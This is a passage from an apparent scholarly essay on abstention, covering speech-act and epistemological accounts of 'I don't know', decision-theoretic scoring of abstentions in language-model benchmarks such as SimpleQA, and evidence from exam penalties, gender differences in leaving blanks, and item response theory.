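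Silence differs from "I don't know" on all four accounts. Searle and Vanderveken point out that "He did not promise" is true of a person who stays silent, but that person hasn't performed the overt act of saying "I do not promise." Silence can even count as agreement. If the reporter says "So the company knew" and the engineer says nothing, the reporter may reasonably carry on as if she had accepted it. In Hamblin's games, a listener who doesn't object to a statement becomes committed to it. Saying "I don't know that" prevents this, so it affects the conversation even when it gives no answer.

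These accounts are compatible, because a speaker can do two things with one utterance. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish the act a speaker overtly performs from other acts it commits her to. If I order you to leave the room, I commit myself to your having permission to leave, without performing an act of granting it. Similarly, the engineer may overtly assert her ignorance and thereby commit herself to asserting neither answer. This seems the best account of the sentence "I don't know", and Frege could accept it, since the only overt act is an assertion.

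Some ways of abstaining work differently from "I don't know." A quiz contestant who says "Pass" isn't describing herself, and "pass" in this use, like "No!", can't go inside an if-clause. If she knows the answer and passes as a joke, she hasn't lied. "Pass" is therefore a better candidate for a third act than "I don't know" is. A chatbot's developers might be dealing with two different acts before they consider refusals and hedges.

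### Questions that have no "no"

If a gallery visitor asks "Who painted this?", the guide can't sensibly answer "No", because there is no statement to deny. But he can answer "I don't know", just as he could to a yes/no question. So abstaining can't in general be a kind of denial, whoever is right about Frege.

Someone might reply that the guide rejects every possible answer at once. Ferrari and Incurvati hold a similar view, on which a person is agnostic about "Who went to the cinema?" if she refrains from committing to any of its complete answers, such as "Alice and Bob".

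But by their own definition, a person can't refrain from believing something he hasn't considered. Suppose the painting is by Judith Leyster and the guide has never heard of her. He hasn't considered whether Leyster painted it, so he hasn't refrained from believing that she did, but "I don't know" is still a good answer. A defender could say that he refrains from believing any of the possible answers in general, without having each one in mind. But then his attitude is really towards the question, not the individual answers.

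Another problem is that a person who says "I don't know" may have ruled out some answers. *Committing to Indecision* (Wagner 2024) gives the example of someone who is asked to name the smallest planet in the solar system. He knows that Jupiter and Saturn are large but can't decide among the other six. He denies that Jupiter is the smallest and is undecided about Mars, and he would express this whole position by saying "I don't know." Wagner describes indecision by the set of answers the person still treats as live, which must have at least two members. The set may leave out answers he has dismissed and others he has never thought of.

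People can also abstain on part of an open question. Ferrari and Incurvati's example is "Bob and Carla did, but I don't know who else went." The speaker asserts that Bob and Carla went and abstains on the rest, so a single label for the whole reply would lose information.

The argument from open questions shows that "I don't know" isn't a denial, but the guide may still be asserting that he doesn't know who painted the picture. That is an ordinary assertion, and it can be false.

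### Suspended judgment as a state of mind

Even if there is no third act, there may still be a third state of mind, which people express when they abstain. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that this state can't simply be the lack of a belief either way, because a person may have no belief only because she has never thought about the question, like Obama in the earlier example.

Requiring the person to have considered the question doesn't solve the problem. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. The first reader sees that she has no evidence and suspends judgment. The second starts to think it over, but the plumber calls about a leaking shower and he forgets the question. Both have considered it and neither has a belief, but only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman adds that a blow to the head could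 in principle leave someone undecided about a question he had never considered. She concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude that represents the person's indecision.

Friedman later took this attitude to be basic and directed at a question. We say that someone is agnostic about *whether* Allan went to the party, or about *who* went, but not that she is agnostic *that* he went. Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, thinks Friedman dismisses too quickly the view that suspending judgment consists of beliefs about oneself. One of Friedman's counterexamples is a person who believes that Norgay reached the summit of Everest but thinks her evidence isn't good enough for knowledge. This person believes that she doesn't know, but she isn't agnostic. Masny allows that this may refute the view that suspending judgment is just believing that one doesn't know. But it doesn't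 refute Sean Crawford's view, on which someone who suspends judgment must have no belief on the matter and believe that she has none.

Whichever view is right, the person in the Everest case could honestly answer "I don't know" when asked whether Norgay reached the top, because by her own standards she doesn't know. So a speaker can abstain while believing one of the answers. A listener who hears "I don't know" can't infer that the speaker is undecided, let alone evenly balanced between the answers.

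Another dispute is about whether animals and children can suspend judgment. Friedman argues that very simple creatures can be curious without having any beliefs about their own minds. Masny replies that this wouldn't show that they can suspend judgment, and that in some experiments crows and chimpanzees seem to keep track of what others believe. In *How should we ascribe the third stance?*, Rosa gives a more relevant case. A cat has often seen its owner move as if to throw a ball, but the ball flew only some of the time, so the cat hesitates when the owner makes the movement again. The cat seems undecided about whether the ball will fly, and it presumably has no view about the quality of its evidence. If Rosa is right, being undecided differs from believing that one is undecided. "I don't know" would then report the belief, although people usually say it because they are undecided.

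Friedman also came to hold that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it, in the sense of having an inquiring state of mind, even if she isn't gathering evidence at the time. Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, rejects both directions of this claim. People who already believe something may still inquire into it to become certain, and an agnostic may have stopped inquiring because she thinks nobody can find the answer. The second objection also seems to apply to Masny's account. He adds a third condition to Crawford's two, that the person intends to judge the matter one way or the other, and someone who thinks the question unanswerable has no such intention.

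Wagner deals with these cases by separating mere indecision from three ways of committing oneself to it. Her amateur astronomer, Uriah, hasn't made up his mind what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang, and is still reading. Agnes, a physicist, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it, so she commits to her indecision as the result of her inquiry. Jane, a juror, has heard one witness of four and is resisting the urge to decide before hearing the others. Luke, a lay judge, believes what he heard on an illegally obtained tape but sets that belief aside in deciding the case because the law forbids him to use it.

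The first three might all say "I don't know", but it makes sense to respond to each differently. A listener could ask Jane again on Friday and send Uriah a good article, while Agnes would need a reason to reopen the question. Unlike them, Luke has a belief about the tape and is only reasoning as if he had none. If someone asked him what was on it, he would be lying if he said "I don't know", but he could truthfully say "I can't take that into account".

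Ferrari and Incurvati draw similar distinctions by asking the agnostic further questions. Someone who answers "can't say" when asked whether Donald Trump has more than 100,000 hairs on his head, but hasn't looked into it, has an ungrounded agnosticism. Someone who has looked into a question may be optimistic, hesitant or pessimistic about whether more inquiry will settle it. A pessimist may still think that there is a fact of the matter. For example, nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but presumably the number was either even or odd.

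Other pessimists conclude that there is no fact to find. Joel Hamkins says this about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Ferrari and Incurvati count him as an agnostic if the only permitted answers are "true" and "false", since he gives neither. But if "neither true nor false" is also permitted, that is his answer, and he isn't agnostic. So whether a reply is an abstention can depend on which answers the questioner allows.

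Rosa points out that part of the disagreement about suspended judgment is verbal. "Suspending judgment" sounds like something a person does, which fits Wagner's use of the phrase, and a blow to the head can't do it for them. Being undecided, however, is a state a person can be in while asleep. Rosa prefers to say that the person is "in doubt", and thinks they can express this by asking "Is it the case?" or by saying "It may be so, but it may not be." Archer also takes agnosticism to involve a questioning stance, whereas belief involves affirming and disbelief involves denying.

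These are good reasons to recognise a third state of mind, but they don't establish a third speech act. If Rosa is right that people can express doubt by asking a question, they can do it with an act that everyone already recognises. They can also assert that they are in doubt, as they can assert that they are tired.

### Whether chatbots perform these acts

If speech acts require only commitments and not states of mind, whether a chatbot performs them depends on whether anyone can hold it to what it writes. Schlöder, drawing on Robert Brandom, explains commitment partly by the penalties for breaking the rules of conversation. The boy who cried wolf, for example, was penalised for his false alarms when people stopped listening to him. People can also stop listening to a chatbot, but it is doubtful that this penalises the chatbot as it did the boy.

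In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can penalize it. In their view, language models trained to be accurate may meet the first condition but fail the second. They also consider the possibility that people use chatbots to make assertions by proxy, in which case the commitment belongs to a person or a company. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne prefer an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", which they draw from how children learn to assert.

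These doubts apply to all the acts. If a chatbot can't assert that a company knew about a fault, it also can't deny that the company knew, or assert that it doesn't know itself. But a reader who accepts a printed "no" still forms a belief about the company, which may be false, while one who accepts a printed "I don't know" does not.

The self-report account is the hardest to apply to a program, because it makes "I don't know" a claim about what the program knows, and it is controversial whether programs know anything. Hamblin's games are much easier to apply, since their rules concern only which statements a player has put forward or withdrawn.

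## What decision theory requires of a score

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options when their outcomes are uncertain. To apply it to AI answers, we need to know only how much each reply is worth and how likely an answer is to be right, so we don't have to decide whether "I don't know" is a third speech act.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, then by answering it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

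p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays when p − (1 − p)L is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2 on average and should abstain.

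The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970) worked it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs such as handwritten digits into categories. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it formally in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The designer sets one penalty for a mistake and another for "rejecting", or declining to classify. The system then rejects an input whenever the expected penalty for its best guess is higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should reject any digit it has more than a 25 per cent chance of misreading, so the threshold is again 0.75.

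Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors when the credit equals the threshold t. Multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t converts the penalty system into the partial-credit one. A right answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores t, and a wrong answer scores −L(1 − t) + t, which is 0 because L(1 − t) equals t. With a penalty of 3, the scores 1, 0 and −3 become 1, 0.75 and 0. Because the same conversion applies to every score, it can't change which reply has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues note that penalties are common in human exams but prefer partial credit because it is easier to understand. If abstaining scores 75 per cent credit, answering is better when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

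Under binary scoring, L is 0, so t is also 0, and even an answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On a question with four options, a model that picks at random scores a quarter of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under binary scoring, whatever the model believes. They assume that the grader would accept at least one of a finite number of possible answers. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer being accepted must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has some chance of being accepted, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a question has no acceptable answer, perhaps because it rests on a false premise, a guess scores 0, the same as an abstention.

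The rule requires an accurate estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a chatbot that is overconfident about dates but not about capital cities might do better with a higher threshold for dates. This is a problem for the chatbot's developers, not a flaw in the score, because a model still gets the highest expected score by answering exactly when its true chance of being right exceeds t.

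### Two models and a program that always abstains

The table gives the results of two imaginary models on 100 questions, with a program that always abstains for comparison.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Abstained | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Score at L = 0 (t = 0) | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Score at L = 1/3 (t = 0.25) | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Score at L = 1 (t = 0.5) | 5 | 25 | 0 |
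| Score at L = 3 (t = 0.75) | −85 | −5 | 0 |

Model A beats B under binary scoring but falls behind once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a third of a point. A has 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones, as if it had answered 40 extra questions and got a quarter of them right. Answering those questions is worthwhile only if the threshold is below 0.25.

With real models the ranking can flip at a much smaller penalty. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a point for a wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. A person who prefers o4-mini on these results must think that a right answer does more than twelve times as much good as a wrong answer does harm.

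At a penalty of 3, both A and B score worse than the program that always abstains. Whether a model beats that program depends on its accuracy on the questions it attempts. If an abstention earns t and an error 0, the model's average gain over always abstaining is

coverage × (accuracy on attempted questions − t).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) both use this identity. Coverage can't be negative, so the gain is positive only when accuracy on attempted questions exceeds t. Model A is right on 50 of the 95 questions it attempts, or 53 per cent, and B on 40 of 55, or 73 per cent. Both fall short of the 75 per cent required when the penalty is 3. If B attempted more questions than A at its current accuracy, it would still score below a model that always abstains, and by a larger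 margin than it does now.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies penalties of 1 and 2 to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had the highest accuracy (42.7 per cent), stays first at a penalty of 1 but drops to fifth at 2. Claude 3 Sonnet got only 5.7 per cent right and abstained on three quarters of the questions, but it comes first at a penalty of 2. Always abstaining would have beaten all eight models at both penalties, because even o1-preview was right on only 47 per cent of the questions it attempted.

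Ravikumar says that a ranking topped by a system that never answers is right as decision theory but useless as a sign of capability. That seems fair. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and most of the answers are wrong, a person is better off not asking. But nobody can tell which model is more capable from the fact that never answering outscores them all.

### The case for a single number

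Ravikumar's paper also contains the best argument against giving abstention an axis of its own, although he himself wants evaluators to report abstention rates. An evaluator seems to have three values to choose, for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Suppose only that a right answer is worth more than an abstention and that an abstention is worth at least as much as a wrong answer. Subtract the value of a wrong answer from all three, then divide them by the gap between right and wrong. Neither step changes how the models rank. A right answer is now worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention

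(value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer).

The threshold is the value of an abstention minus that of a wrong answer, divided by the value of a right answer minus that of a wrong answer. An evaluator who awards 4 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −2 for a wrong answer has a threshold of 3/6, or 0.5, and will rank models exactly as one who awards 1, 0 and −1. So two evaluators who disagree about all three values disagree about at most one number that affects the ranking. Once they agree on that number, each model gets a single score by which it can be ranked.

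A defender of the separate axis has to explain what it would add. Suppose a penalty of 1 suits a librarian's needs, and at that penalty B scores 25 and A scores 5. A's lower abstention rate gives her no reason to choose it. If abstentions annoy her, she should have given them a lower value, which would have lowered the threshold and changed the scores.

The argument is sound for someone who has one use in mind, knows how bad an error would be there, and can treat all errors as equally bad. But evaluators publish results for people with many different uses. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz will check each answer anyway and loses little from a wrong one, so A suits her better. Someone checking whether a wild mushroom is poisonous may want B, or neither. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for cases where some errors are worse than others, makes the general point that using confidence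 to make decisions requires specifying how bad each possible outcome would be.

Ravikumar proposes publishing the score at a range of thresholds. Every reasonable set of values reduces to a threshold, so a sweep from 0 up to 1 covers them all. But every score in the sweep can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. If L is the penalty for a wrong answer, A, with 50% right and 45% wrong, scores 50 − 45L, and B, with 40% right and 15% wrong, scores 40 − 15L.

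Developers also need to know whether a low score comes from errors or abstentions, and they can't learn this from a single number, as the SimpleQA example showed. At a penalty of 1, model A scores 5, and so would a model that got 5 questions right and abstained on the other 95. Developers would need to get A to abstain more often, but they would need to improve the other model's knowledge, or get it to answer more questions if it could already answer more of them correctly.

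Who gets the abstentions matters too. Ravikumar imagines a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it isn't competent to answer them. The abstentions are appropriate, and a score that penalizes errors rewards them, but Swahili speakers get fewer answers than English speakers, and the overall score doesn't show this difference. He recommends reporting each group's abstention rate alongside its accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. If the model abstains far more often in Swahili but is just as accurate when it answers, it may be abstaining without good reason.

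These replies do not affect the mathematics of the reduction. They are reasons to report abstentions separately, but not to award them points on a further scale that no threshold could capture.

### Risk and coverage

Sometimes nobody can say how large a loss to assign to an error. Franc and colleagues give the case where the losses from an error and from an abstention are measured in different physical units. One alternative is to limit "selective risk", the share of attempted questions that the system gets wrong, and aim for the highest coverage, the share of questions attempted, within that limit. A hospital might set the limit at 5 per cent. Another is to set a minimum coverage and aim for the lowest selective risk, as a help desk might if its software has to handle 80 per cent of calls.

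Franc and colleagues prove that these two approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy. The system should find its best guess, give it as the answer if the expected loss from being wrong is below a cut-off, and abstain if the loss is above it. When the loss equals the cut-off, the system may have to choose at random to hit a target exactly. The hospital's and the help desk's targets determine their cut-offs, so by choosing a target each implicitly decides how heavily to penalize errors.

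A risk–coverage curve shows risk and coverage at every cut-off. To draw one, an evaluator makes the model answer every question and state its confidence, then ranks the answers from most to least confident. Suppose the fourth, seventh, eighth and tenth of ten ranked answers are wrong. If the system gives only its top three answers, coverage is 30 per cent and the risk is zero. With the top six, coverage is 60 per cent and one answer in six is wrong. With all ten, four in ten are wrong. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and a lower number is better. Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage at random.

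A threshold score combines a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones with its ability to choose when to abstain, and the curve helps to separate the two. In the earlier results, model A had 95 per cent coverage and a risk of 47 per cent, while B had 55 per cent coverage and a risk of 27 per cent. These single points don't show whether A is worse at telling good answers from bad or just has too low a cut-off for answering. If A also stated its confidence, an evaluator could remove its 40 least confident answers. If 10 of these were right and 30 wrong, A's coverage and risk would match B's, and its developers could get the same result by raising A's cut-off. If A's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, removing 40 answers would leave the risk at about 47 per cent.

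But the curve depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence. A model that states confidences of 99, 98 and 97 per cent gets the same curve as one that states 60, 50 and 40 per cent for the same answers, even if the lower figures are accurate and the higher ones are greatly exaggerated. Someone who used the first model's figures to decide which answers to trust would accept far too many. The AURC therefore can't replace a score for the decisions a model makes.

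### Scoring across many thresholds

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which does take the size of the confidence into account. The model gives an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1. The evaluator then imagines equal numbers of users at every threshold t from 0 to 1, each of whom accepts the answer if s is at least t. A user scores 1 if she accepts a right answer, −t/(1 − t) if she accepts a wrong one and 0 if she ignores the answer.

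If the answer is right, a share s of the users accept it and gain a point each, so the average score over all users is s. If it is wrong, those who accept it are penalised, and the average is s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. A wrong answer scores about −0.19 at 50 per cent confidence, −1.40 at 90 per cent and −3.62 at 99 per cent.

Under this score, stating one's true probability of being right gives the highest expected score. If the true probability is p and the stated probability is s, the expected score is s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s). Raising s increases the first term and decreases the second, and the two effects balance when s equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

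The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability s and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It too can be derived by averaging over thresholds t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this type by first scaling the points to keep them within bounds. On Terven and colleagues' scale, for instance, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Averaging these points over all users, with zero for those who reject the answer, and then doubling the result gives 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right minus the Brier penalty.

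Both averages give every threshold equal weight, but they penalise confident errors very differently. A wrong answer given with 99 per cent confidence loses 3.62 points on the first and 0.98 on the second, although the most a right answer can score is 1 on both. The difference arises because the penalty on Wu and colleagues' scale grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. Moon explains that proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of threshold scores, so choosing a rule means choosing how much weight each threshold gets. Evaluators who average over thresholds are therefore still deciding how bad errors are, but the decision is in the formula, where readers are less likely to notice it. Wu and colleagues allow for other weights in safety-critical uses.

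In their tests, GPT-4o got 11.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems right and scored −5.06, well below a smaller Mistral model that was less accurate but less overconfident. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, whereas a model that stated zero confidence every time would have scored 0.

### Would stated probabilities make abstention unnecessary?

Under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, a system could answer every question and attach a probability to each answer. Asked who painted a picture, it might reply "Judith Leyster, 20 per cent". A visitor making conversation could pass this on as a guess, while an auctioneer would ignore it. Nobody would have to decide in advance how much an error matters, and an art historian could follow up a lead that they would not have got from "I don't know". On both of the averaged scores above, an answer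 with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, just as an abstention does. Abstention then looks like the lowest point on a scale of confidence, and seems to need no separate score.

This would be a good argument if the numbers reflected the models' actual confidence and people used them properly. Kalai and colleagues object that some people disregard low-confidence warnings, and that withholding the answer may be better for them. Models don't always act on their stated confidence either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the stated penalty far outweighed the potential reward.

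Evaluators need to know how often a model's answers are right as well as how accurate its probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time, state 0 per cent confidence every time and have no calibration error, the usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy. Its Brier score would also be perfect. A model that was always right but always stated 0 per cent confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, although it never hallucinated.

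If models may still abstain, an evaluator has probabilities only for the questions they answered. Ravikumar warns that a model that answers only when its confidence is high will look better calibrated for that reason alone. He therefore wants coverage, the share of questions answered, reported next to any calibration figure and, strictly speaking, would compare models only when their coverage is the same.

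Open-ended questions raise another problem, because the gallery guide who has no painter in mind has no answer to assign a probability to. He could invent a name and give it a probability near zero, but "I don't know" is shorter and less likely to mislead.

Sextus would have had a different objection, that a proper scoring rule can't score someone who declines to give a probability. His sceptic won't call any claim about providence probable, and presumably couldn't state 50 per cent either. Decision theory can justify letting people abstain without loss, but the justification doesn't assume a separate state of suspended judgment and can't show that there is one.

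### Burns's Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, keeps abstention and probabilities together. He adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and looks at the probability the model gives to each option as its reply. In its basic form, his Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

(probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

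The score runs from −1, for a model that is certain of a wrong answer, to 1, for one that is certain of the right one. A model that is certain to say "I don't know" gets 0. Evaluators can also weight wrong answers more heavily, which raises the threshold for guessing just as a larger L does.

In Burns's main example, the right answer is C, and two models each assign it a probability of 40 per cent. The first assigns 59 per cent to wrong answers and 1 per cent to "I don't know", so its score is (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.1881. The second assigns 21 per cent to wrong answers and 39 per cent to "I don't know", so its score is (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or +0.1159. An evaluator who looked only at each model's most probable reply would give both full marks, because that reply is C in both cases. DCS gives the second model a higher score because it assigns less probability to wrong answers and more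 to abstaining.

A three-way score can detect this too, if the evaluator samples many replies from each model. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the first model would average 0.40 − 0.59, or −0.19, and the second +0.19. The last factor in DCS then lowers the second model's score again for its abstentions, which had already lowered it by taking probability away from the right answer.

Burns deliberately doesn't make DCS a proper scoring rule. He argues that exam questions have settled answers, unlike tomorrow's weather, and that the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour instead of accurate probabilities. But DCS can reward a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model correctly believes that one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has a 40 per cent chance. If it reports 60 and 40, it scores 0.2 when the first answer is right and −0.2 when the second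 is, for an average of 0.04. If it reports 100 per cent for the first answer, it scores 1 or −1 and averages 0.2, five times as much.

Burns tested six fairly small models on twelve benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, from a model with 68 per cent accuracy on that benchmark. The gap is partly due to the different scales, because even a model that was certain of every answer and right 68 per cent of the time would score only 0.36.

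The formula also treats "I don't know" as one more option competing with A, B, C and D for probability. Only one of the four answers can be right, but C can be right even when the model doesn't know it. The 39 per cent in Burns's example measures how likely the second model is to abstain, not how likely C is to be true.

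## Evidence from exams, surveys and votes

Examiners have long had to decide how to score questions that people leave blank. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*.

### Formula scoring

The quarter point comes from formula scoring, a rule that sets the penalty at 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options. A student who picks at random is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so her expected score is

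1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0,

the same as for a blank. Suppose she knows 30 answers out of 50 and guesses blindly at the other 20, each with five options. On average she gets 4 of the 20 right and 16 wrong, and the 16 errors cost her the 4 points she gained. She ends with 30, the number she knew.

This penalty sets the threshold for answering at 1/k. A student's favourite option always has at least a 1/k chance of being right, because the probabilities of the k options add up to 1. On average, then, answering is never worse than leaving a blank, as Budescu and Bar-Hillel point out in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). If she can rule out one of five options, guessing among the rest gains her an average of 1/16 of a point (1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4). Formula scoring only removes the expected gain from a blind guess, so it is much milder than most penalties that AI researchers discuss.

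A VoxEU column explains that examiners want to deter guessing because luck adds noise to the scores. But the penalty reduces the noise only if it leads some students to leave questions blank. If everyone answered all 50 questions, a student with R right answers would score R − (50 − R)/4, which ranks students in the same order as R.

Exams with such formulas typically tell students not to guess, so a student who obeys can score lower than one who doesn't. Budescu and Bar-Hillel add that good instructions are very hard to write for people who misjudge their own uncertainty, or who want something other than the highest expected score. For example, if the pass mark is 30, a student who is sure of 30 points should stop there, while one who is sure of 29 should guess. They recommend counting only right answers.

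### Who leaves questions blank

The largest experiment on this took place in a mathematics contest for schools in the Madrid region. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed 9,906 tests from the contests of 2016 to 2018. Each test had 25 questions with five options, and a right answer earned 5 points. On the first 13 questions, errors and blanks both earned 0. On the last 12, errors still earned 0 but a blank earned 1 point. Answering those questions therefore raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20 per cent, the same threshold as on the old SAT.

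Girls left more blanks than boys even on the first 13 questions, where a guess could only help. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations, and it grew by 0.14 when blanks earned a point. Girls ranked on average about 51 places behind boys in a field of roughly 1,000, and the reward for blanks put them about 10 places further back. Question order doesn't seem to explain the increase, since Iriberri and Rey-Biel found no such change between the two parts of the test in the 2013 to 2015 contests, which used one scoring rule throughout. The gap was widest among able students and not significant among weaker ones.

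They attribute most of the difference to risk aversion, but their measure of it is weak. They asked the contestants to complete the sentence "When omitting a question was worth 1 point, I answered the question…", with choices from "when I was absolutely sure" to "always". That is close to asking how many questions they left blank. A girl who left many blank because she doubted her answers, not because she disliked risk, might well also have chosen "absolutely sure".

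Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) reports a laboratory experiment with history questions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. The two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence, and attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

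Admissions data from Turkey also suggest that a general dislike of risk only partly explains why people skip questions. According to *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, women on the quantitative track skipped more questions than men, especially in mathematics, but the gap reversed in literature. If women skipped questions only to avoid risk, they should have skipped more in literature too.

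Researchers disagree about how much penalties for wrong answers harm women. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that Funk and Perrone found no harm to women in a university microeconomics class, and that Akyol, Key and Krishna estimated only small effects. They count Baldiga among those who found that penalties put women at a significant disadvantage, along with Coffman and Klinowski (2020), who studied university admissions in Chile in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*. These researchers agree that women leave more blanks when errors and blanks score differently. Two people with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one is more willing to guess.

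The wording of the rule also matters to people. In work cited by Iriberri and Rey-Biel, Espinosa and Gardeazabal showed that a risk-averse person will leave more blanks under a penalty for errors than under a reward for abstaining, even when both have the same threshold. The arithmetic of formula scoring applies to any test-taker, but the findings about risk and gender describe people. They can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, whose responses to a penalty have to be tested directly.

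### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The College Board, which runs the SAT, announced in March 2014 that it would stop deducting points for wrong answers. It called the new scoring simpler and more transparent (College Board, 2014). Its specifications, *The Redesigned SAT*, add that the change would help students use their time efficiently and remove test-taking strategies irrelevant to what the exam measures. Commercial pressure may have played a part in the redesign as a whole. *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs* (Adams, 2014) quotes Mark Schneider of the American Institutes for Research, who pointed out that the SAT was losing market share.

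The new exam, which students first took in 2016, also has four options per question instead of five. A student who guesses at random on all 52 reading questions will get 13 right on average and lose no points for the other 39.

The College Board's reasoning is sound for an admissions test. It wants to measure reading and mathematics, and differences in students' willingness to guess interfere with that. But someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether it will make up an answer when it doesn't have one, so the test should also measure its decision to answer. The SAT's example gives AI evaluators no reason to ignore abstentions, though it is a good warning against a single score that mixes knowledge with willingness to guess.

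### A second trait beside ability

Specialists in mental measurement can estimate each person's ability and tendency to leave questions blank as two separate quantities, rather than giving every blank a fixed value. This is the closest human precedent for measuring abstention on its own axis.

The method extends item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ gets a question of difficulty b right with probability

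1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent, and if it is one unit higher, the probability is 73 per cent.

The model needs some way to treat blanks. Suppose a student answers 15 of 20 questions and gets 12 right. If the examiner counts blanks as errors, she scores 60 per cent. This overlooks the chance that she would have solved some of the other five. If the examiner ignores the blanks, she scores 80 per cent. This assumes that her blanks carry no further information about her ability, which is doubtful if she skipped the questions because they were hard.

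Holman and Glas, in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (2005), propose a procedure that tests whether blanks can safely be ignored and corrects for them if not. The examiner records whether each person answered each question and fits a second model to those records. In a simple version, the probability of answering is 1/(1 + e^−(ξ − g)), where ξ is the person's tendency to answer and g measures how strongly the question puts people off. The examiner estimates ability and ξ together, along with their correlation ρ.

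What an examiner can infer about ability from a blank depends on the correlation, ρ, between ability and the tendency to answer. Suppose both traits are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a joint bell curve. If a student's tendency to answer is ξ, the examiner should expect her ability to be ρ × ξ before looking at whether her answers are right. The table shows this expected ability for a student whose tendency to answer is two standard deviations below average.

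| Correlation between ability and tendency to answer | Expected ability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 standard deviation below average |
| 0 | Average |
| −0.5 | 1 standard deviation above average |

Her right and wrong answers then change the estimate, and the more questions she has answered, the less her blanks affect it. If the correlation is zero, the examiner can ignore the blanks.

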